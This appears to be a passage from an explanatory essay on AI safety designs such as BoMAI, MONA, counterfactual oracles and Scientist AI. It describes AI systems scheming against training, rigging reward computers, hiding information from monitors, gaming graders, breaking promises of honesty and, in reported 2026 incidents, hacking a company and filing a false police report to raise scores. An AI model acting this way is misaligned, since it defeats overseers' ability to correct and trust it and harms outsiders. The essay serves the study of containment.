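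Mateusz describes the same pressure on "tool AI", which recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. Agents that act on their own are much more useful in many fields, so the people in charge have a reason to bend the rules. If a rule is vague, these people can also follow its wording while defeating its purpose. BoMAI's rule about the door is fairly precise, but owners could still lengthen the episodes or bring more equipment into the room.

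Cohen answered that operators wouldn't abandon the safety measures if they believed humanity would be wiped out without them. He added that the incentive to build dangerous AI exists with or without BoMAI. His first point depends on how sure the operators are of this. A company might accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe to get ahead of its competitors. If ten companies did so independently, the combined risk would be nearly 10 per cent.

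When the commenter pressed him on competition, Cohen asked what could solve it other than technical proposals and international treaties, and said people could work on the two separately. He later worked on the political side. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms that prefer one plan to another when they expect the first to serve their goal better over a long period. They also proposed that governments strictly control the resources needed to build these agents, and discussed mandatory reporting.

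The reason for a ban is that nobody can safely test such agents. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it either a real opportunity, which it might take, or a fake one, which it might recognise. Cohen said in the Center for AI Policy interview that governments should relax the rules once scientists understand how to make these agents safe. He suggested the amount of training computation as a rough first measure of capability.

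A boxed agent with short episodes would presumably remain legal, since it doesn't plan for the long term. But a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, bar developers from building any system that surpasses human cognition and performance. BoMAI would fall under that ban if it became as capable as its designers expect. The piece argues for regulating what agents may do in the real world as well as how intelligent they are, which would suit a boxed agent better.

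Even the 2024 proposal would leave BoMAI with competitors. Cohen wanted to exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act with roughly human ability however well they imitate. They would need no sealed room and could work directly in the economy. People would accept the inconvenience of the box only if BoMAI gave much better answers than these systems.

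## Do trained neural networks care only about the current episode?

A neural network can end up with goals that reach beyond the current episode even if engineers reward it one episode at a time. BoMAI is myopic because its planning rule adds up only the current episode's rewards. A neural network has no such rule. It consists of many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them to make behavior that earned reward more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting network's goals. Here, saying that a network "cares about" something means only that its choices depend on how it expects that thing to turn out.

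A practical BoMAI might keep part of the original guarantee. If engineers used a network only to predict replies and rewards, and a separate program searched for the actions with the highest predicted total reward, the search would still cover only the current episode. The guarantee disappears if the network chooses the actions itself, as today's language models do.

### Two networks with the same rewards

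Suppose engineers train two networks in BoMAI's room. One chooses its text to maximise the current episode's reward. The other chooses its text to get many copies of itself running next year, and it predicts that engineers will keep networks that earn high rewards. Both do good work and earn 8.0 per episode, so training does not favour either.

The two networks would differ over the scheme to rig the reward computer, which does not reduce reward within the episode if the operator arranges it after ten steps of honest work. Only the second network has a reason to prefer the scheme, and training would not discourage it unless persuading the operator interfered with the task and lowered the current reward.

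*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term "training-gamer" for a model that understands its own training process and deliberately tries to score well in it. Some training-gamers would want the score for its own sake, like an employee who loves good performance reviews, while others would want it as a means to something else, like an employee who needs good reviews to get a raise. Carlsmith calls a training-gamer a schemer if it wants the score as a means to power.

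A high score might bring power later because it protects the model's goals. Carlsmith retells an example that Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. Engineers are training a robot to go to point A, but its goal has become reaching point B. If it heads for B during training, the training will change its goal. So it goes to A until training ends, and then to B as often as it likes. The example is hypothetical, and in 2023 Carlsmith knew of no AI that had developed this kind of scheming naturally.

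*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a counterargument. A schemer has to keep working out that good performance serves its distant goal, and keep checking whether this is still true. That extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it may disappear and leave a model that just wants to do well. This seems plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the model to want to do well only until the end of the episode.

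Training can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how. If training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to its reward, then

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers receive an average reward of 0.8 while the rest receive 0.6. The trait's share rises to about 13 per cent after one round and 66 per cent after ten.

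*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy setting. The learner was a table of action probabilities, and its reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward function included neither. A trait's frequency could not change if no available action showed it. A wish to be around next year could presumably spread in the same way if it tended to accompany careful work, but a table of probabilities can't show whether it does in real networks.

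### The unit that training rewards

Even if a network cares only about the current episode, that episode may be longer than its designers think. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period such that training won't actively penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards. By this definition, a single game of chess isn't an episode if training gives the model credit for a sacrifice in that game that helps in the next one, even if the programmer calls it an episode.

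David Krueger, who won one of Cohen's prizes for criticising the BoMAI draft, studied one way this can happen. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a program that recommends articles and is judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and his colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it.

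In their experiments, adding an outer training loop brought back far-sighted behaviour in learners that were supposed to consider only their immediate reward. The learners still train in the usual way, but the outer loop also compares how they do over longer periods and adjusts them accordingly.

Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the current reward but subtracts 2 from the next one. A learner that considers only the current reward always takes the shortcut. Over 100 steps it gains 100 and loses 198, so it finishes 98 points behind a learner that never takes it. An outer loop that keeps the learner with the higher total will keep the second learner, even though the inner training gave no weight to future rewards.

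Engineers could easily make this mistake with a boxed network. If they trained several networks in separate rooms and each month kept the one with the highest total reward, they would be selecting for anything that raises rewards in later episodes, even though every episode would still end when the door opened. In the rigging example, counting the next 100 episodes, honest work was worth 808.0 and honest work followed by rigging was worth 1,008.0.

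Krueger and colleagues worked with simple learners, so they could not show how strong the effect would be in a large network. But the incentive to influence later episodes comes from the outer loop and does not depend on the learner's intelligence. There is no obvious reason why a more capable network would be immune, and it would probably find more ways to influence its later episodes.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. One episode may cover several transcripts if their combined results determine a single reward. An episode may also be shorter than a transcript. For example, if a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work for mistakes, the work and the checking are different episodes.

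Episode length matters because a model that pursues only the current episode's reward can gain from taking power only if it has time to do so before that reward arrives. Overpowering humanity would be hard while building one training exercise, but easier for a model that treated its entire deployment as a single episode. BoMAI's door physically fixes the episode's length, but only for an agent that already counts its reward from when the door closes to when it next opens.

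### Training one step at a time

Engineers can shorten the unit still further. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that trains a model to consider only the immediate step. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The two kinds of training favour different actions:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest *reward now + expected rewards later*.
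- MONA favours the action with the highest *reward now + approval now*.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. A model trained this way can still make progress on a long project, but the foresight comes from the overseer. BoMAI could use its first step to win the operator over and collect higher rewards in the other nine steps. MONA gives a model no reason to do that unless the overseer approves of it.

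Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. They gave both methods the same rewards in the two environments that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model turned a written request into test cases and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded first for writing valid, correct tests, however little they covered, and then for the share of those tests that its program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy. For example, if the request is for a program that recognises prime numbers, ten tests that all use primes are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The results were similar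 across ten training runs with each method.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject the application. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality 100 per cent of the time. The model could therefore earn much more reward by hiding the applicant's nationality in the rewritten text.

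Ordinary training taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary was favorable, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When only her nationality was changed to English, the summary described the margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration. The penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model's score dropped sharply when the researchers switched only the nationalities, which showed that nationality was driving the decisions. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and switching the nationalities did not affect its score.

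The model may not have hidden the information to get past the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still used the hidden code. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach two steps to cooperate in secret, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes the secrecy.

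The third environment was a small grid on which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. Its reward was 1 for each box, minus 0.01 per step. A camera was meant to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then deliver both. For example, delivering one box honestly in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and delivering both in 30 steps would earn 1.70. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. Here the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added random errors to that policy, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon that was long enough for the task and too short for the trick.

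This benefit is easy to lose. In another experiment, the researchers made approval in the loan task depend on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, and the hidden code came back. The overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible, without waiting to see how it turns out. BoMAI's operator likewise has to enter the rewards before testing any answer outside the box.

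MONA's main drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing problems is usually enough.

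The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that lists the expected answers. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be, just as BoMAI could mislead its operator. The researchers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but add that nobody knows how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

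Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises MONA's objective gains nothing by controlling later states or rewards, however capable it is. A trained network may have picked up other goals, and they accept that it might cheat over several steps even though MONA doesn't encourage it to. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had built in the opportunity to cheat. The experiments show that the training objective can determine whether a model learns such a trick, but they can't show what goals a far more capable model would have after the same training.

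Redwood Research suggests that MONA might produce models that care only about the return on a single action, which would make them even more short-sighted than BoMAI. A single action is far too little to take over the world, but a model might cooperate with itself across many actions. If it gained control of the reward system in later actions, it could easily give the earlier ones high reward, so even a slight tendency to return favours might be enough. Redwood Research describes the arguments against such cooperation as very fragile and does not place much trust in them.

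### Models that work for the grader

Companies now train language models on many tasks with an automatic grader, which might run a program's tests or compare an answer with the correct one. A model can do well by working on the task or by figuring out what the grader rewards. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the designers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test of whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, each favoring what its documents describe the grader as rewarding,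 the model was trying to satisfy the grader.

They planted these beliefs through training because a model may disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt, or recognise the situation as a test and act accordingly. When they put the conflict in a prompt instead, one model chose the users' side because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that developed its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

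| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 9 per cent figure is more informative. That version became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said the company's leadership preferred a finished task.

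Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 programming tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 sided with the grader more often. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, so it had not simply become more obedient to the documents in general. In a separate experiment, they compared the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with a version that had learned to cheat in training. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the other.

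The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this why the results differ.

One possible reason is how varied the training was. If it covers 1,000 kinds of task, a network practices a trick that suits only one kind in a thousandth of the episodes, but it practices working out what the grader rewards in all of them. *Physics of RL* builds a toy mathematical model of the competition between such tricks and reward-seeking, in which reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough.

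Researchers are trying to test such arguments with measurements. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework could help engineers notice that a goal is spreading while they can still change the training. But it has to start from traits researchers know how to measure, and a far more capable model's goal of having power next year might not show in its behaviour at all.

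### Is a grader-seeker as contained as BoMAI?

A model that wanted only its grader's approval for the current episode would be quite close to BoMAI, because it would have no use for power that arrived after its last reward. But Højmark and colleagues measure whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behavior, and this can't distinguish a model that simply likes approval from a schemer that pleases the grader to protect a long-term goal.

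*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, treats this question as unresolved but suggests that current models are probably closer to wanting approval for its own sake. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied the late version of o3 thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is", whereas many people's first reaction was that o3 was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying.

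Current models also run without BoMAI's box. Harry Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that in 2026, models hacked a company, meddled with government data and sent the police a false report of a murder, all to improve their test scores. If that explanation is right, the models didn't need goals beyond the episode to harm the outside world, because they could reach it before the episode ended.

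In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a different boundary, between graded and ungraded tasks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including ones that encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated readily on tasks with a grader. When an ordinary user asked it to help with a terrorist plot, it refused as reliably as the normal model, but it would help if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. This boundary is somewhat reassuring for a chatbot, but offers very little reassurance about BoMAI because its operator grades every step.

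A network might also care about a different part of the grading process than its designers intend. Carlsmith lists several parts, including the evaluator's judgement, the number in the computer's memory and the final change to the weights. These nearly always agree during training, so training can't determine which one the network cares about. This is the same problem as the one with given and stored reward. If a network cares about how its weights change, and engineers change them only after the door has opened, the network has a reason to influence what happens outside, even if it cares only about the current episode. Changing the weights before the door opens would remove that particular reason.

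It is even less clear what a reward-seeker would do when nobody is giving rewards. Redwood Research thinks it might act as though it were still in training, because there is a small chance that it is. OpenAI reported that by the end of a capabilities training run, its researchers sometimes found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

Developers could learn more from what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They put a model in an isolated container, give it real control over its own rewards, and tell it truthfully that they may not use it again if it misbehaves. Suppose honest work earns 8.0 per episode and rigging the test earns 10.0. A model that cares only about the current episode would rig the test. A more dangerous model that also counts the next 100 episodes would behave well and pass, because it would compare 10.0 from rigging with 808.0 from honest work.

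The test works only if the model believes the developers. If they train a model not to rig the test, they may only teach it to suspect a trick, or they may end up with a model that cares about staying in use. Redwood Research fears that if developers repeatedly removed the models that reveal themselves, they would be left with the ones that don't.

Real networks would probably have mixed goals, and a small concern for the future might be enough to cause trouble. Suppose a network values each point of reward from the next 100 episodes at a thousandth of a point now. Honest work is then worth 8.8 (8.0 from the current episode and 0.8 from later ones). A rigging scheme that doesn't reduce the current reward is worth 9.0 (8.0 and 1.0), so the network chooses it. If the persuasion lowered the current reward to 7.5, the scheme would be worth only 8.5 and the network would choose honest work. The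 network would therefore look myopic in any test that made it give up reward now for reward later, but it would still take every opportunity to influence the future without losing current reward.

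## Can an agent be made indifferent without a sealed room?

In principle, an agent can be indifferent to part of the world without being sealed off from it, if its objective gives it nothing to gain there. Three designs take this approach, and each relies on its own assumption instead of a sealed room.

### Believing in the box

In 2019 a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether Cohen needed a working box, or whether it would be enough for the agent to believe that it couldn't influence the outside world.

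If BoMAI falsely believed that interfering outside didn't affect its reward, it would be indifferent to the outside for as long as the belief lasted, because it plans with its world-model and not with the real room. Cohen and colleagues want the belief it learns to be true. Because BoMAI keeps learning, a false belief would have to survive everything the agent observes, tries and works out.

Suppose the room leaks, and in one episode in 100, something that BoMAI's text set off outside comes back and changes a reward. A world-model with a sealed room might explain such a change as a typing error, with a probability of one in 10,000. Even if this model starts out a million times more probable than a model that includes the leak, the model with the leak becomes more probable after about 380 episodes on average.

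The false belief could last much longer if the leak has an effect only when the agent deliberately uses it, since ordinary work would then provide no evidence of the leak. But the mentor might find the leak by accident, or the agent might infer that it exists. An agent that knows how sound travels through plasterboard would have to make an exception for this particular wall to believe it is soundproof.

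The designers could protect the belief by giving every leaky model a prior of zero, but that would exclude the true environment and so violate the Prior Support Assumption.

A more robust approach is to have the agent plan under an assumption it knows is false. A civil servant can work out the best budget assuming that taxes stay the same, while knowing that they will rise. News about taxes doesn't invalidate the exercise, because the civil servant never believed the assumption.

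### An answer scored only when nobody reads it

The counterfactual oracle answers questions on the supposition that nobody will read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about it: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the maximum reward for escaping, and at least one message would persuade people to let it out. The design works like this:

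1. Somebody asks for a number, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes a forecast.
2. Usually, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic scorer waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

A message that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets zero whenever it has readers. If F is the real figure and o the forecast, the scorer can use −(F − o)². The oracle then does best with

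o = expected value of F, given that nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

In one example, a company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and publishing that raises the profit to 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

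People therefore get a forecast for a world slightly different from their own, which is an advantage when they want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that forecasts of risks should ideally be self-defeating. If the oracle predicts that a flood will kill 1,000 people, the residents can read the forecast and leave.

In place of a sealed room, the design needs hidden answers that stay hidden, a scorer that nobody can manipulate, and an outcome that somebody can measure. To ask whether a treatment works, people must be willing to test it even when they haven't seen the answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might then forecast what happens when people read the second's answer. Learning is also slow. If the system hides one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions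 to get 1,000 scores.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the agent uses for planning, so people can read every answer the agent actually gives. The drawback is that the agent's model must accurately predict a situation that never occurs.

The difference between the reward given and the reward stored is again a problem, because a reader could later overwrite the zero recorded for a published answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that this zero is never changed.

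### Short answers from a safe list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens next, so this oracle is not indifferent to the outside world. But it has very few ways to influence it.

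The oracle can still choose an answer because announcing it makes it more likely to come true. Suppose it has to name next week's best-performing share. If nobody heard its answer, company A would have a 50 per cent chance of coming first and company B 20 per cent. Naming A would attract a few buyers and raise A's chance to 55 per cent. Naming B would raise B's chance to 70 per cent, because B's price jumps whenever anyone buys, so the oracle would name B. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

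Several safe answers may also combine into a dangerous one. If the designers trust messages of up to five bits, they might ask two oracles to each provide half of a ten-bit answer. Unless someone can check and reward the first half before the second oracle runs, both oracles could gain by jointly sending a ten-bit message that frees them. A single oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could do the same, so this design needs short episodes, as BoMAI does.

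### Ignoring one route to the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a way to remove an agent's incentive to use a particular part of the world. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. A user's political beliefs are one example.

The agent values each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default action. The delicate part still affects the reward, but the agent gets no credit for changing it.

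Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push that person into the river. They treat the person's position as delicate.

| Plan | Ordinary value | Value if the person's position can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
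| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary agent pushes, and the path-specific agent takes the long way round. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path and collects 10. It has no incentive to keep the person dry, but it never uses the person's position as a means to an end.

The same method could in theory remove the incentive to rig BoMAI's reward computer. If its objective treated the reward computer as delicate, the far-sighted agent that valued rigging at 1,008.0 and honest work at 808.0 would value both at 808.0. It would then gain nothing from rigging, even though it plans far ahead outside a sealed room.

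To calculate these values, the designers have to estimate what would have happened to the delicate part anyway. They can simulate a policy they trust, extrapolate from how that part usually changes, or assume it stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the resulting objective has no incentive to control the delicate part. When the agent acts over several steps, the true values combine two histories that can't both happen, so experiments alone generally can't reveal them, but a simulator can calculate them.

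Making an agent indifferent without a sealed room requires a correct causal model. If the designers mark the reward computer as delicate but forget the cable that leads to it, the agent still has a reason to tamper with the cable. BoMAI's designers also need a complete list, but theirs covers the ways a signal can cross a wall, and it is probably much shorter than a list of everything outside that could affect a reward.

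Farquhar and colleagues also need the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that an agent with no interest in changing it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable. They tested their method on the simulated article recommender from Krueger's experiments, with users' preferences as the delicate part. The recommendations were about as accurate as under ordinary training, and preferences drifted more slowly. They still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes a little. Dai, who worried that BoMAI's ideas might spread by accident, was in effect doubting that human culture is stable in this sense.

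### A predictor with no goals

Another approach is to build a system that makes predictions but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Scientist AI. Michael Cohen, a co-author, also designed BoMAI. Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could help researchers, or check what other AI systems propose to do. To keep its forecasts from influencing events such as elections, it could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

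Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with Cohen again among them, set out a safety argument for the core of the system, which they call the Predictor. It has three main ingredients:

- **Labelled claims:** The training data distinguish "somebody wrote X" from "X is true". A post that reads "an AI should resist being switched off" becomes a fact about its author, which the Predictor has to explain and has no reason to imitate.
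- **Training that ignores consequences:** Engineers train on a fixed set of data, and never favour a Predictor because of what its answers brought about. They may not even choose between saved versions by how well each did in use, which would be an outer loop like the one in Krueger's experiments.
- **Separate code for acting:** A program called the scaffold pursues goals and proposes actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), it might propose installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the risk of harm, and the system holds back if the risk is too high.

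Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can take into account the effects of publishing its own forecast. Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if published. If the Predictor announces a 5 per cent chance of a bank run, depositors may stay calm and make that figure right, but announcing 90 per cent may cause a panic that makes that figure right too. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that in this design the scaffold chooses which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by written rules that people can audit.

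### How rare is a dangerous predictor?

The safety argument concerns harms that would take many wrong estimates. If a harmful plan has to pass 20 checks, and the Predictor wrongly passes each one a tenth of the time at random, the plan succeeds once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. A Predictor that let such plans through reliably would have to make mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues prove that

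probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of fit to the training objective, with each Predictor weighted by how likely it is before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is 10<sup>−12</sup> and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is 10<sup>12</sup> instead, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

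Nobody has measured C or R. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument has to show why C and R should be small. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that goal-directed predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But accurate predictors also take up an exponentially small part of that space, and training still finds them, so R has to be small even among Predictors that fit equally well.

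As for C, Bengio and colleagues argue that no training signal leads towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. That accident may not be so unlikely, because training rewards a network for representing how people plan and deceive, which it must do to predict them well. The same mechanisms might also make the network dangerous. Cohen discussed a similar question in the 2019 thread with a commenter who was willing to bet, at even odds, that unintended goals are not much easier to avoid in networks trained to predict than in networks trained to act. Cohen wasn't sure, but guessed that such goals were about as likely in a model of the environment as in a network that imitates people.

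The argument also assumes that a perfectly trained Predictor would be safe. Training aims for the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would reach from the same data. If hypotheses with scheming inhabitants dominated those probabilities, as Christiano feared for the universal prior, a perfectly trained Predictor would repeat the inhabitants' lies. Bengio and colleagues accept that their theorems don't settle whether the ideal probabilities would reveal the relevant dangers. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

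*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more general limit. For any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe, there is an agent that it gets wrong on every input. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on its own code and then does the opposite of what the program predicts. No program can therefore label every agent correctly, but this is a weaker objection to Scientist AI, which evaluates one action at a time and can decline to answer.

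In practice, Scientist AI may arrive too late. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan is to train it from scratch, while the leading companies already have very capable models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, which is very little by those companies' standards. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio is nonetheless "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

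### How the designs compare with BoMAI

| Design | What has to be true | What its designers proved | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | The room is sealed, and accurate models that aren't benign need more memory than the true one | With a severe enough memory penalty, the agent very probably ends up planning only with benign models | A full specification that no computer can run |
| Counterfactual oracle | Hidden answers stay hidden, and nobody can manipulate the scorer | The best answer is the correct forecast for a world without readers | A small network that forecasts invented profits |
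| Path-specific objective | The causal model is right, and side effects are harmless | An agent that maximises the objective has no incentive to control the delicate part | A toy ice-cream problem and a simulated recommender |
| Scientist AI | Dangerous Predictors are rare, training doesn't favour them, and the ideal probabilities are safe | The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Requirements for a system still in development |

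The results for the oracle and the path-specific objective apply to an agent that already pursues exactly the objective its designers wrote down. BoMAI's theorem also covers what the agent will come to believe about its reward. Only the Scientist AI result addresses which network will come out of training, and it depends on two numbers that nobody knows.

Designers can combine a sealed room with an objective that makes the agent indifferent to the outside world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles already sit in a box that lets out only answers, and a path-specific agent could work in a sealed room too. One practical advantage of the room is that engineers can test much of it before they switch the agent on. They can measure how much sound gets through a wall, but they have no comparable instrument for finding an arrow missing from a causal diagram.
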